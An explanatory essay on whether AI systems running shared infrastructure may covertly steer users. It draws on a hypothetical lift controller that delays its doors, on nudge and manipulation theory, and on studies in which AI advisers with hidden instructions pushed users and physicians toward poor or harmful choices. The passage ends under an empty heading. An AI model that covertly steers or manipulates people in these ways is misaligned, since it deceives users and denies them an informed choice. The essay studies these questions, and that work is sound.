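# Should AI systems that manage infrastructure be allowed to steer users covertly?

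## What does it mean for an infrastructure AI to steer people covertly?

Infrastructure AI is artificial intelligence that controls a shared service people depend on, such as a building's lifts, a road network, an electricity supply, a data network or a widely used AI model. The service's settings affect how people use it. A longer red light on one road leads some drivers to take another, and a slow connection in the evening leads some people to download files in the morning instead. Steering means choosing those settings so that people predictably take one option over another. Steering is covert when its existence or purpose is hidden from the people being steered.

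In a hypothetical ten-storey office building, an AI controller runs the lifts. The owner wants a lower electricity bill, so the controller holds the doors open a few seconds longer than boarding requires. Over some weeks, people going to the lower floors tire of the wait and start to walk. The lifts make fewer trips and use less energy. Nobody has told the occupants about the delay, and most of them think the lift is getting old. Researchers did delay the doors of real lifts in a 1981 experiment.

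### Nudges, defaults, friction and sludge

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the vocabulary for this kind of influence in their 2008 book *Nudge*. *Nudge, not sludge* (Thaler, 2018) describes choice architecture as the environment in which people choose. In the office building, this includes the position of the stairwell, the signs in the lobby and the timing of the doors. *Nudge* defines a nudge as any feature of that environment that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding any options or much changing economic incentives.

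That definition is loose. Hansen and Jespersen (2013) point out in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice* that, taken literally, it would count a 10,000-volt electric shock as a nudge. They favour a version by Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, under which an influence is no longer a nudge once it makes the alternatives take appreciably more time or trouble, or bring appreciably more social disapproval. The lift delay easily meets the 2008 definition. Whether it meets the stricter one depends on what counts as "appreciably" more. Five seconds is little to a healthy person going to the second floor, who can take the stairs instead, but a colleague on crutches has no way to avoid the wait.

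*A Better Nudge Definition for Behavioral Public Policy* (Tor, 2026) leaves out cost and defines nudges as interventions that rely primarily on behavioural processes, whatever their goal and whether or not they are ethical. By this definition, the delay is a nudge to the extent that it works by irritating people, but less clearly one if they simply compare times and find the stairs quicker. Since "nudge" fits the case only on some readings, "steering" is the safer term for the whole class.

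A default is the option a person gets by doing nothing. In the lift, the long hold is the default, and a passenger can cut it short by pressing the door-close button, if the button works. Defaults matter because people tend to stay with them. Mills (2022), in *Finding the ‘nudge’ in hypernudge*, gives the standard example of a form that registers new drivers as organ donors unless they decline.

Friction is extra time, effort or loss of quality attached to an option. The added seconds at the lift doors are friction, and so is a speed hump, but a driver can see the hump and knows what it is for. Friction is hidden when someone adds it on purpose and users either don't notice it or think it is accidental or natural.

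Sludge is friction that works against the person who meets it. UChicago News gives the example of a newspaper that sells subscriptions with one click but makes customers phone during limited hours to cancel. Scholars disagree about what counts as sludge, as Newall (2022) shows in *What is sludge?* Sunstein applies the word to frictions that separate people from what they want, including waiting time, and accepts that some sludge helps people by delaying an impulsive act. Thaler uses it only for what is bad. Newall would count any technique that leaves people worse off by their own judgement, whether or not it involves friction. Under another definition he reviews, a nudge towards one option is automatically sludge on the others, so a nudge towards healthy food is sludge on the rest. By that definition, the lift doors' five-second delay is both a nudge towards the stairs and sludge on the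 lift. If sludge has to harm someone, whether the delay counts depends on the passenger. An employee who had been meaning to exercise may gain from it, while one carrying a box of files to the eighth floor loses by it.

### What an operator can hide

The building's owner could be open about the doors in several ways. Ivanković and Engelen (2019), in *Nudging, Transparency, and Watchfulness*, observe that a nudger can separately disclose a nudge's time and place, its goal, its technique and the presumed cause of its effect, and can be exact about one while staying vague about another. Four facts matter for the lift, and a different notice would disclose each.

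| What the operator can hide | A notice that would disclose it |
|---|---|
| The general rule | "Our lift doors sometimes stay open longer than boarding requires." |
| The purpose | "We want people to take fewer lift trips, to save electricity." |
| The psychological mechanism | "Short waits irritate people, and irritated people tend to walk." |
| The particular instance | "These doors are now staying open four seconds longer than necessary." |

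Any of these notices can appear without the others. If the tenants' handbook contains only the general rule, readers will probably assume that the reason is safety. If the owner announces only a plan to cut lift energy by a tenth, tenants learn the purpose but nothing about the doors. A countdown display above the lift would show each long hold as it happens but not the reason for it. The mechanism is a special case because the operator may not know it. Ivanković and Engelen repeat the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff's caution that behavioural studies often establish that a change in surroundings alters behaviour without establishing why. A controller's logs could likewise record fewer trips after longer holds but nothing about irritation.

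In *The Ethics of Nudge*, Bovens (2008) uses a thought experiment to distinguish a general rule from its particular instances. Suppose a government tries to reduce obesity by splicing subliminal images of happy carrot-eaters into a television programme, each shown too briefly for viewers to notice. The government can announce that it does this, and viewers still won't notice any of the images. Bovens calls the announcement "type interference transparency". A plainer name is policy disclosure, which means publishing the general rule by which people are steered.

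Case notice goes further, because the person learns at the time that someone is steering this particular choice. Bovens imagines a billboard beside a cafeteria counter explaining that the healthier snacks come first because customers are then more likely to take them. He doubts that placing the snacks first would work as well with the billboard up, and he settles for the weaker requirement that a watchful person be able to spot the individual nudge and identify the intention behind it. This requirement is detectability, which Bovens calls "in principle token interference transparency". Ivanković and Engelen stress that nearly everyone may still miss a detectable nudge.

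The cafeteria passes Bovens's test because diners can see the food and the order someone has put it in. The lift does much worse because an occupant can't tell why its doors stay open. Someone with a stopwatch could find that they stay open for nine seconds, but the cause could be a faulty sensor, a safety setting or a slow passenger rather than an energy policy. Disclosing the policy would help only partly, because an occupant who had read it could suspect it was behind any long wait but couldn't confirm it.

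### What AI adds to a fixed design

A simple timer could also hold lift doors open. The delay would be the same for everyone every day, so one employee could measure it and tell the rest. An AI controller can try holds of three, five and eight seconds on different floors at different hours and count how many people take the stairs afterwards. If it finds that passengers for the second floor give up after five seconds and passengers for the ninth never do, it can set each hold accordingly. With data from staff badges, it could do so for each employee. Yeung, in *Algorithmic regulation*, describes the general form as a system that continuously collects data from the setting it regulates and adjusts its own operation towards a goal fixed in advance.

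The best-known name for this sort of influence is "hypernudge", which Yeung (2016), in *‘Hypernudge’*, illustrated by comparing a speed hump with Google Maps. Neither forces the driver to do anything. The hump is the same for every vehicle, including ambulances. Google Maps tracks the car and the traffic, and if the driver ignores a suggested turn, it suggests another route from the car's new position. In a hypernudge, designers personalise the setting in which someone makes a choice, and software adjusts it in real time using that person's behaviour and population-wide trends. The designers also receive the data and can use them for other purposes. Yeung also notes that a hump slows only one or two vehicles at a time, while a single change by Facebook can reach millions of people at once.

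In *Invisible Influence*, Susser calls such settings "adaptive choice architectures" and asks what would happen if a cafeteria were arranged differently for every person who walked in. One of his examples, taken from Ryan Calo and Alex Rosenblat, is Uber, which used to show its drivers coloured maps of demand with the exact extra pay on offer in each area. In October 2015 it kept the colours but removed the figures. Drivers had learned to head for the red areas, and the new design relied on that habit without promising them a specific amount.

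Mills thinks that personalisation alone doesn't justify a new word. American schools needed only a short computer script to send students different text messages depending on how far they had got with a financial aid application. He reserves "hypernudge" for a system of nudges that changes over time in response to feedback. In practice, he says, the difference is that hypernudges follow people. A speed hump stays the same after a driver takes it at full speed, but an employee who waits out a five-second hold may meet an eight-second one the next day.

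Adaptation also makes the general rule harder to publish. A timer's rule is a number, but a learning controller's rule may be little more than its target, "fewer trips", with delays that change every week. Mills gives Facebook's News Feed as an example of the difficulty. In 2013 its engineering manager said the ranking used up to 100,000 variables, while a journalist's analysis a year later attributed three quarters of the variation to five. Mills uses the second figure only as an illustration, but the gap makes it unclear what an honest summary of the rule would have contained.

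*How long is too long?*, a 2025 study of waiting times and stress, suggests that a lift system could track overly frustrated passengers, measure their waits and change the information it displays according to their age, gender and demeanour. The aim is to make waits feel shorter. A system that can recognise who is losing patience could also work out who is about to take the stairs.

### Why infrastructure is a special case

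Mills cites Marjolein Lanzing's observation that people cannot opt out of a hypernudge without quitting the service altogether. A driver can easily switch off a map application, and a shopper who dislikes one website can usually try another. But quitting infrastructure, such as a workplace's only lifts, a power supply or a city's roads, may mean changing jobs or moving house.

People also tend to assume that delays have technical causes. Susser draws on philosophers who argue that users stop noticing a tool once they are good at using it, and on the designer Don Norman's advice that "tools should be noticed only when they break". When a website loads slowly, users turn their attention to the computer and then to the modem or router, looking for a fault rather than a policy. This habit makes friction easy to hide in infrastructure. The occupants of the office building have noticed the wait,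 but they attribute it to an old motor.

People can also be encouraged openly to take the stairs. *The Power and Peril of Precise vs. Round Health Message Interventions* reports an experiment at the Leuphana University of Lüneburg in which researchers put up posters with health messages where people chose between lift and stairs, and counted daily lift rides. A person who reads such a poster can see that someone wants them to walk and can disagree, whereas the slow doors give the passenger no message to disagree with.

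Even the operator may not know about the steering. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of thirty experts, describes AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with less human oversight than before. A supervisor may see only the final output and miss the earlier events that mattered. A building manager who gives the controller an energy target and reads the monthly bill could be unaware of what it does with the doors. The steering would then be just as hidden from the occupants, even though nobody had lied to them.

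### Steering and ordinary operation

A slow service steers people when someone has slowed it to discourage demand, but most slow services have not been slowed on purpose. If two hundred people arrive at nine o'clock, a queue forms at the lifts and some of them walk, but nobody made the queue to get them to walk. Similarly, an AI model that answers slowly because its servers are busy is operating normally, but its operator would be steering people if it gave weaker answers to expensive requests so that people made fewer of them.

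One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the delay would remain if it changed nobody's choice. The doors would still need to stay open for a wheelchair user, but holding them to send people to the stairs would only waste time. If safety requires four seconds and the controller holds the doors for seven, the last three are steering. The test also works when no engineer chose the delay. If the controller keeps a longer hold because fewer trips followed it, the hold is there for its effect on people's choices. The test is hard to apply, however, because the evidence is in logs that the occupants cannot see.

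Thaler and Sunstein argue that it makes no sense to oppose nudging as such, because some arrangement always influences people's choices. Hansen and Jespersen agree that such influence is unavoidable, but they reject the conclusion because they think deliberately intervening to change behaviour brings responsibilities. For example, lift doors must stay open for some length of time, but an owner who chooses that length to change what people do is responsible for the effect in a way that the owner of an old, slow lift is not.

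People can disagree about how much the owner has to answer for, because the delay is small, the saving is real, and theories of manipulation differ on whether hiding an influence is enough to make it wrong. The question is when, if ever, the operator of a service that people cannot easily avoid may steer them without telling them, and how much it must disclose about the rule, its purpose, the mechanism and the particular instance when it does.

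## How much can hidden influence change what people do?

The slow lift doors in the hypothetical office building have a real precedent. *Reducing Elevator Energy Use* (Van Houten, Nau and Merrigan, 1981) compared two ways of getting people to use lifts less. In the first, the researchers posted the lifts' weekly energy use on each lift door, and later added signs beside these notices asking people to take the stairs to save energy and improve their health. In the second approach, they delayed the closing of the doors, so that every journey between floors took longer. The notices saved no energy, with or without the signs. The delay cut energy use by a third in all the lifts.

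The energy figure alone does not prove that anyone changed their behaviour. A lift that waits longer at each floor makes fewer trips in an hour, so it could use less energy even if the same people still rode it. A second experiment therefore counted passengers too. The delay again reduced energy use, and fewer people took the lift.

The researchers then shortened the delay step by step, and the savings continued. People may have formed a habit of walking, or a shorter delay may have been enough from the start. Either way, an operator who wanted to hide a delay could begin with a long one and shorten it until few passengers would notice. A controller that learns by trial and error could arrive at the same schedule without anyone planning it.

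Van Houten and colleagues compared slow doors with normal doors and with notices, but they did not compare a secret delay with an announced one. The saving of a third is therefore evidence of how waiting affects people, but not of what secrecy adds, since passengers would have had to wait even if they had read a full explanation of the delay.

Open appeals sometimes do better than the 1981 signs did. Researchers at Aarhus University installed coloured lamps that turned red when the electricity supply was producing a lot of carbon dioxide. With the lamps, the share of people taking the lift rather than the stairs fell from about 87% to 84%. Other visible prompts have backfired. *Promoting workplace stair climbing* reports that footprints leading to the stairs reduced stair climbing, both alone and together with encouraging banners on the steps.

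Feedback about energy can also work outside lifts. *A randomized field experiment comparing nudges and boosts for household electricity conservation* describes a 24-week trial in student housing. Feedback comparing residents' consumption with a norm reduced electricity use, as did separate tips on saving power, for a total saving of about seven megawatt-hours. One likely reason for the difference from lifts is that a household can change its own consumption, while a number on a lift door reflects the use of everybody in the building.

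### The average nudge

A cut of a third is very large by the standards of research on nudges. Reviewers who combine many experiments convert the results to a common scale, usually in standard deviations, which measure how much people differ from one another to begin with. By convention, a shift of 0.2 standard deviations counts as small. The average of the published results is too high because experiments that find an effect are more likely to be published than experiments that find none. Statistical methods can estimate the size of this publication bias, but they rely on assumptions about which studies are missing.

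After these corrections, the average effect of nudges is hard to distinguish from zero. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) describes how two teams reanalysed the data behind a much-disputed review in 2022. One team, led by Szászi, put the corrected average at −0.01 standard deviations, with a margin of error that included zero. A larger review in 2025 pooled 14 earlier meta-analyses covering more than 1,600 studies and about 30 million participants. It found a small positive effect on average, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero after correction, according to Stehlík (2025) in *Signal vs. Noise*. The reviewers also found no circumstances in which nudges reliably did better, perhaps because most of the meta-analyses were of poor quality (they rated most as low or critically low).

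Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues (2025) found a slightly more favourable result in 269 meta-analyses of 6,327 randomised trials. The average effect fell from 0.173 to 0.063 after correction, which is small but clearly above zero. However, they pooled nudges with incentives and "boosts" (which teach people to make better decisions), so the remaining effect may not come from nudges.

The research-methods blog Data Colada rejects both the 2022 review's average and the corrected versions of it. It argues that the review combined results too different for any single number to mean much, and that correcting the average doesn't fix this. The objection matters for the lift because a slow door takes time from everyone who uses it, whereas a reworded letter leaves the options themselves unchanged. An average made up largely of letters, labels and defaults could be near zero even if delays had a large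 effect.

### AI advisers with a hidden aim

An AI model that many people consult can steer them through its recommendations, without slowing anything down. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025; final version in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, September 2026) tested how far people follow an adviser that is secretly working against them. Each of the 233 participants worked through three problems, either about money, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or about emotions, such as a fight with a close friend. Every problem had one good option and three poor ones. The poor purchases included a product that did not exist and one that tied the buyer to a subscription. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI adviser for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

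One group had a neutral adviser that tried to help. The second group's adviser had a hidden aim. Under its instructions, it scored 100 points if the user ended up preferring one particular poor option, 50 for any other poor option and none for the good one. The third group's adviser had the same aim and also had a set of established psychological tactics.

Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that an AI adviser's hidden aim multiplied users' odds of preferring a poor option by roughly five to eight. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so this does not mean five to eight times as many people. The share of users preferring a poor option rose by up to 38 percentage points for the financial problems and up to 20 for the emotional ones. Most users noticed nothing wrong. In the financial problems,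 97.5% of users called the neutral adviser helpful, compared with 86.8% for the one with a hidden aim and 78.9% for the one that also had tactics.

The tactics did not reliably add to the effect, but they may have made the adviser's hidden aim easier to notice. Among people who discussed financial problems, 28.9% of those who spoke with the tactical adviser mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13.2% of those whose adviser had only the hidden aim. An operator who wanted to steer people covertly would therefore have had little reason to use them.

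These numbers probably overstate the effect a hidden aim would have in ordinary life, because Sabour and colleagues compared bad advice with good advice and had no group without an adviser. The neutral adviser moved people to the best option in 31.7% of the financial cases, compared with about 5% for the two advisers with a hidden aim, so part of the gap comes from good advice that the steered users didn't get. The 2025 version of the paper also gives two different figures, 28.3% and 35.8%, for how often people with the neutral adviser switched to a poor financial option. With either figure, the hidden aim raised the rate by more than 20 points.

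The choices were hypothetical too, and people may take less care when nothing is at stake. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had participants make a donation decision with real incentives after talking to an AI chatbot, another person or nobody. Participants judged the chatbots more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the three groups. People can therefore find an adviser convincing without acting differently. This result doesn't contradict Sabour's, because Maier and colleagues were studying ordinary advice.

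Knowing a subject well does not reliably protect people from hidden influence. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) gave 225 physicians from 42 countries anonymised cases from their own field, neurocritical care, which is the intensive care of patients with serious brain conditions. Each physician unknowingly used the same AI model under two sets of instructions, one telling it to steer them towards correct decisions and the other towards harmful ones. Under the harmful instructions, harmful decisions rose from 2% to 49%, and correct ones fell from 83% to 25%. More experienced physicians were not clearly safer. Of the 190 who made at least one harmful decision under those instructions, 141 reported nothing unusual about the model. Only two physicians said they suspected systematic steering.

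A colleague could later identify a harmful treatment as a mistake, but much of the steering an infrastructure operator might want to do involves choices without a wrong answer, such as stairs or lift, or one of two roads of similar length. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports the closest experiment on that kind of choice. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released it in October 2026. Fifty specialists in causal inference, the use of data to work out what caused what, worked with an AI coding agent to study an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended whether to expand or end it.

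Before making a final recommendation, they had to make four analytical decisions, each with two defensible answers. One decision, described in Turner's *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026), was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent. A coin flip settled which answer the agent would favour for each decision and for the final recommendation. The agent argued honestly. Its hidden instructions, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), told it not to falsify data and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way.

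The specialists chose the agent's side in 86% of the analytical decisions, where chance would give 50%. Following a colleague on a toss-up may be reasonable, but the agent also changed the minds of people who had already chosen. Its lean raised the rate of switching sides by 53 percentage points. The effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 points, and could be due to chance. In an exploratory analysis, however, the agent's leanings on the four earlier decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. Controlling the small technical choices seems to give someone a lot of influence over the final recommendation.

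Afterwards, 77% of the specialists repeated the agent's arguments when they explained their choices, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. The sample is small, and KIberblick notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had begun. Still, the 72-point difference between the groups steered in opposite directions is far too large to be an accident of sampling. The specialists could read everything the agent argued, but they didn't know that a coin flip had decided which side it would argue for.

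### Eight weeks of stealth persuasion

In all of these experiments, people were talking to the AI about the decision it was steering. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a chatbot that could steer people only when an opportunity arose. They built their own chatbot service and paid registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups for another eight weeks.

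The subject was universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. In the stealth group, the chatbot argued against each participant's view of the policy whenever it could do so naturally, such as when someone asked about jobs or household money. The second and third groups used an unmodified chatbot, but at the end the third group also had one conversation in which an AI openly tried to change their minds.

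Eight weeks with the stealth chatbot moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale, which is barely distinguishable from zero. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points. Velez and colleagues estimate that in a yes-or-no vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the stealth chatbot would have changed the result by one percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

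It would be a mistake to conclude that secrecy makes persuasion ten times weaker. The two groups received very different amounts of persuasion.

| | Stealth chatbot | Open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Who received the argument | 60% of the group, at least once in eight weeks | Everyone, by design |
| Typical length | 54 words on basic income in a conversation | 212 words |
| Place in the conversation | A remark in passing, on a related subject | The whole subject |
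| When researchers measured opinions | At the end of the eight weeks, often long after the remark | Immediately afterwards |

The 60% was hard to reach. After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had come across the subject of basic income, so the researchers added an economics story to the daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. The chatbot still raised basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

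Low exposure explains only part of the weak effect. Among people who received the argument, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings heard the argument more than twice as often as others but were no more persuaded. Timing may have mattered, because the effect was larger, at 0.099, among people whose conversations gave the chatbot an opening within a day of the final survey. However, people fell into this group because of what they chose to talk about, so the figure is only suggestive.

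A side experiment in the same project tested a hidden slant in conversations about the subject itself. Before the eight weeks began, the researchers paid participants to talk to the chatbot about social media. They instructed it to present social media favourably to some participants and to give the others a balanced account. The slanted version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times as much as the stealth campaign, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later. Social media is a different subject from the campaign's, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the campaign's weakness came from making the case only in passing.

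This also helps to explain the gap between the stealth campaign and Sabour's advisers. Sabour's participants had come for advice on a particular choice, discussed it at length and gave their answer straight afterwards, while the stealth chatbot had to slip a few sentences into a conversation about something else. That difference probably explains the gap. It is less likely that people were harder to sway because they hold firm views about politics and none about fitness trackers, since Velez and colleagues chose basic income precisely because most Americans have not made up their minds about it.

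Participants partly noticed the stealth campaign. They were more inclined than users of the unmodified chatbot to say that theirs was trying to persuade them (by 0.128 standard deviations) and that it felt biased (by 0.120). They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they had sent about as many messages. The campaign changed people's opinion of the chatbot more than their opinion of basic income.

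### What carries over to infrastructure

Velez and colleagues explain their small effect by noting that people must receive a message and then accept it before it can persuade them. Friction requires neither step, since everyone who takes the lift has to wait for the doors, whatever they believe. Because the wait takes up people's time, the near-zero average for nudges is a poor guide to how strongly hidden friction could affect them. The best direct evidence is still a pair of lift experiments from 1981, and a fall in energy use can't be converted into standard deviations of opinion, so nobody can say exactly how much stronger friction is than a change of wording. But in the same study, notices that didn't inconvenience passengers had no effect, while a delay cut energy use by a third.

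How much people respond should depend on what else they can do. If a controller makes a lift less convenient, people who can take the stairs avoid some of the inconvenience, while those who can't face all of it every day. A controller that counts only lift trips will record the switch to the stairs as a success, without recording the burden on people who still need the lift.

Some infrastructure AI gives advice as well as controlling conditions. When a driver asks a navigation service for a route, or an employee asks the company's AI model which supplier to use, the system is in much the same position as the advisers in the experiments by Sabour, Barrit and Herdağdelen. The person has a decision to make, and often several answers are reasonable. None of those experiments involved drivers or took place on a working service, so the size of the effect on real roads is unknown. The eight-week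 experiment is only a weak reason to expect a small effect, because traffic does not take weeks to come up when people use a navigation service.

Velez and colleagues are somewhat reassured that covert influence can lose a company customers, since users who sense a bias can move to another chatbot. That check is much weaker for infrastructure, because tenants who become suspicious of the lift doors cannot switch to other lifts.

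## Is covert steering manipulation?

Tenants who found out about the lift doors might well say the owner had manipulated them. The word is usually an accusation, but philosophers disagree about what it means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last revised March 2026) sorts most definitions into three groups, which treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery or as pressure. The lift fits none of these neatly. Its owner hides a purpose, as manipulators often do, but the doors change people's behaviour by making them wait, which is closer to charging a fee than to playing a trick.

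### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentional, covert influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. Influence is covert if people are unaware of it and could not easily work out that it had affected their choice. The weaknesses include mental shortcuts that almost everyone uses, such as following the crowd, and an individual's particular fears or money troubles. Persuasion and coercion are different because people usually notice them. By this definition, a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level is plausibly manipulative, although Susser et al. add that it may still be justified. Bovens required only that a watchful person be able to spot a nudge, and he accepted a similar cafeteria.

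The lift doors are covert by this definition, since passengers can time the delay but can't tell the reason for it. It is less clear that the doors exploit a weakness, because disliking a wait is not a flaw in reasoning, and a passenger who takes the stairs because they are quicker has made a good decision. The definition fits better if the controller uses badge data to identify the people who lose patience soonest and makes them wait longest.

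Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, denies that manipulation has to be hidden. He borrows a counterexample from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, in which a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes to New York. She sees what he is doing but still feels guilty and cancels the trip. In a harsher case from Moti Gorin, a worker who wants a promotion openly tempts a rival, a recovering alcoholic, to start drinking again. Susser and colleagues suspect that people who seem to manipulate openly have usually tried to hide their tactics and failed, and they add that people who know about an influence can take it into account. The suspicion is plausible for many guilt trips but not for Gorin's worker, who doesn't try to hide the plan.

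Klenk also objects that the definition makes manipulation depend on how alert the victim is. If only successful hiding counts, an occupant who works out the lift policy is no longer being manipulated, and the obvious remedy is to train occupants to be watchful rather than to restrain the owner. Susser and colleagues can answer part of this objection. They treat the attempt to hide as central and say only that the manipulator has not succeeded if the target finds out. On their account, the lift's owner is trying to manipulate everyone in the building and succeeds with those who never discover the policy.

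Sunstein worries instead that "hidden" is too vague. A picture of diseased lungs on a cigarette packet works partly through disgust, and it would be odd to call the picture manipulative because the packet doesn't explain the psychology. Defenders of the definition can reply that smokers know roughly why the picture is there, whereas lift passengers don't know why the doors are slow.

### Bypassed reason and trickery

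Another idea is that manipulation bypasses reason, as subliminal advertising would if it worked as well as people imagine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why this is hard to turn into a definition. A strict definition excludes guilt trips and nagging, because their victims still think about what to do. If the definition covers every non-rational influence, it includes graphic warnings about texting while driving and even dressing well for a job interview.

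Some philosophers therefore require only that the influence make a person's reasoning worse. Massimo Renzo holds that manipulators interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, leading those people to do the wrong thing, or the right thing for the wrong reason. Whether the lift case is manipulation on this view depends on which reasons matter. A passenger who takes the stairs because they are now quicker has responded correctly to a reason about time. But if the real case for walking is that it saves electricity, the same passenger has done the right thing for the wrong reason.

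Robert Noggle's trickery account, which *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls the most influential but rejects, is more specific about the fault. In a 1996 paper he argued that beliefs, desires and emotions each have standards. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the choice. Manipulators try to make someone's state of mind fall short of these standards. An occupant who blames the wait on an old motor has a false belief, and an owner who keeps quiet because the mistake is convenient comes close to trickery. The case for calling it trickery is weaker if it never occurred to the owner that people would blame the motor.

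Nagging is the standard counterexample to this account. A teenager who asks for a new phone forty times has deceived nobody. Noggle replied in a 2025 book that this kind of pressure, like trickery, works by inducing a mistake, because people give in against their own better judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether pressure works this way. If Noggle is right, a lift passenger who storms off to the stairs in irritation after four seconds, when waiting would still have been quicker, has made a mistake, but one who compares the times and decides to walk has not.

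### Careless influence

Klenk looks at the influencer instead of the victim. By his definition, M aims to manipulate S if and only if:

- M aims to get S to do, think or feel something, b, by some method, m; and
- M disregards whether m reveals to S any reasons that S may have for b.

A useful check is whether M would have chosen the same method even if it had shown S no reasons. If so, M fails. An owner who puts up a poster about electricity because it explains why walking is worthwhile would pass, but one who picks the door delay because it cuts trips would fail, whether or not anyone knew about it. On this view, secrecy isn't what makes the delay manipulative, although people can hardly learn about electricity from a delay they don't know about.

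The obvious objection is that the definition covers too much. Most sellers care more about making a sale than about showing buyers their reasons, so much ordinary commerce would count as manipulative. Klenk accepts this and replies that manipulation, as he defines it, is not always wrong. Parents regularly manipulate small children and are often right to. The reply is consistent, but it means that calling the lift's owner manipulative does not settle whether the owner has done anything bad. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk later replaced "carelessness" with "indifference", because the earlier word suggested laziness, whereas many manipulators plan with great care.

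Sunstein earlier defined an action as manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflection. Klenk objects that many influences are not meant to engage reflection at all and are still not manipulative. Sunstein could reply that his definition requires only sufficient reflection, and a candidate's smart suit may leave an interviewer able to reflect as much as the interview requires. They would then disagree about how much reflection people are owed.

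His 2025 book *Manipulation* is less concerned with an exact definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sunstein doubts that a definition could capture the everyday idea of manipulation, and he proposes a legal right against certain forms of it, for which an approximate definition would be enough. He applies the right to artificial intelligence and to sludge. Sludge, as the encyclopedia describes it, need not be secret, so the right could cover the slow doors even with a notice beside them.

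Shlomo Cohen, in another 2025 book, also gives up on a strict definition. He thinks influences are more or less manipulative depending on how many typical features they have, such as getting into someone's head, exploiting psychological vulnerabilities, lacking transparency, having effects the person doesn't want and departing from what people expect. The slow lift lacks transparency, departs from expectations and has unwanted effects on anyone who can't use the stairs, but it hardly gets into anyone's head. On Cohen's view it would fall somewhere in the middle, where he thinks much influence is harmless.

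### A delay is also a cost

The wait is real, which is a problem for every account of manipulation that requires a fault in the passenger's thinking. If the stairs take 40 seconds and the delay raises the lift journey from 38 seconds to 43, a passenger in a hurry has a good reason to walk. Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation, unlike coercion, "does not interfere with a person's options" but distorts how the person decides. By that standard the owner has not manipulated the passenger, because the delay changes one of the options. The philosopher Claudia Mills likewise prefers to reserve the word "manipulation" for changes in how people see their situation.

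Other philosophers accept that someone can manipulate people through their circumstances. In an example by Joel Rudinow, a man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward pretends to a police officer that he is about to kill himself. The officer believes him and takes him to the hospital. The psychiatrist sees through the act, but the hospital's rules require her to admit him. She has no false belief, yet it seems natural to say he manipulated her too. Like her, the lift's passengers act sensibly in a situation someone else has arranged, but unlike her, they don't know who arranged it.

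The pressure account covers the delay most easily. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King call it manipulation when a patient, neither convinced nor forced, takes a drug because the doctor has made it clear that they would be upset by a refusal. The lift's owner also attaches a disadvantage to a choice they dislike. But so does a council that charges drivers to enter the city centre, and few people would call a signposted charge manipulation. Rudinow counted pressure as manipulative only when it plays on a supposed weakness that the target will be unable to resist. That definition excludes the charge, and probably the lift as well.

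Changing one thing at a time helps to separate the cost from the deception. Suppose that the doors stay open five seconds longer than safety requires, and the owner does one of the following:

- The owner puts up a notice explaining that the delay is there to get people to walk and save electricity.
- The owner says nothing.
- The owner puts up a sign claiming that the lift is faulty.

The wait is the same in all three cases, so anyone who cares only about speed should make the same choice in each. The false sign can still change some decisions, because people may take the stairs for fear of getting stuck. If the same sign stood beside a lift with no delay, it would plainly deceive everyone who walked because of it. They would be acting sensibly on a false belief, like the person in an example by Susser and colleagues who cleans the house because a partner has lied about a visit from their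 mother. The silent delay works mostly through the wait and only slightly, if at all, through what people believe about it.

| Account | Delay with an honest notice | Delay with no explanation | Delay with a false "faulty" sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Not manipulation | Manipulation if impatience counts as a weakness | Manipulation |
| Bypassing reason, taken strictly | Not manipulation | Not manipulation | Not manipulation, since people still reason |
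| Trickery (Noggle) | Not manipulation | Manipulation if the owner wants people to blame a fault | Manipulation |
| Pressure | Manipulation, if any added cost is enough | The same | The same |
| Carelessness about reasons (Klenk) | Not manipulation if the owner wants people to see the reasons | Usually manipulation | Manipulation |

The accounts differ most on the silent delay, which is also the option an operator is most likely to choose. Saying nothing avoids the effort of telling a lie and the evidence a lie leaves.

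### What the false belief takes away

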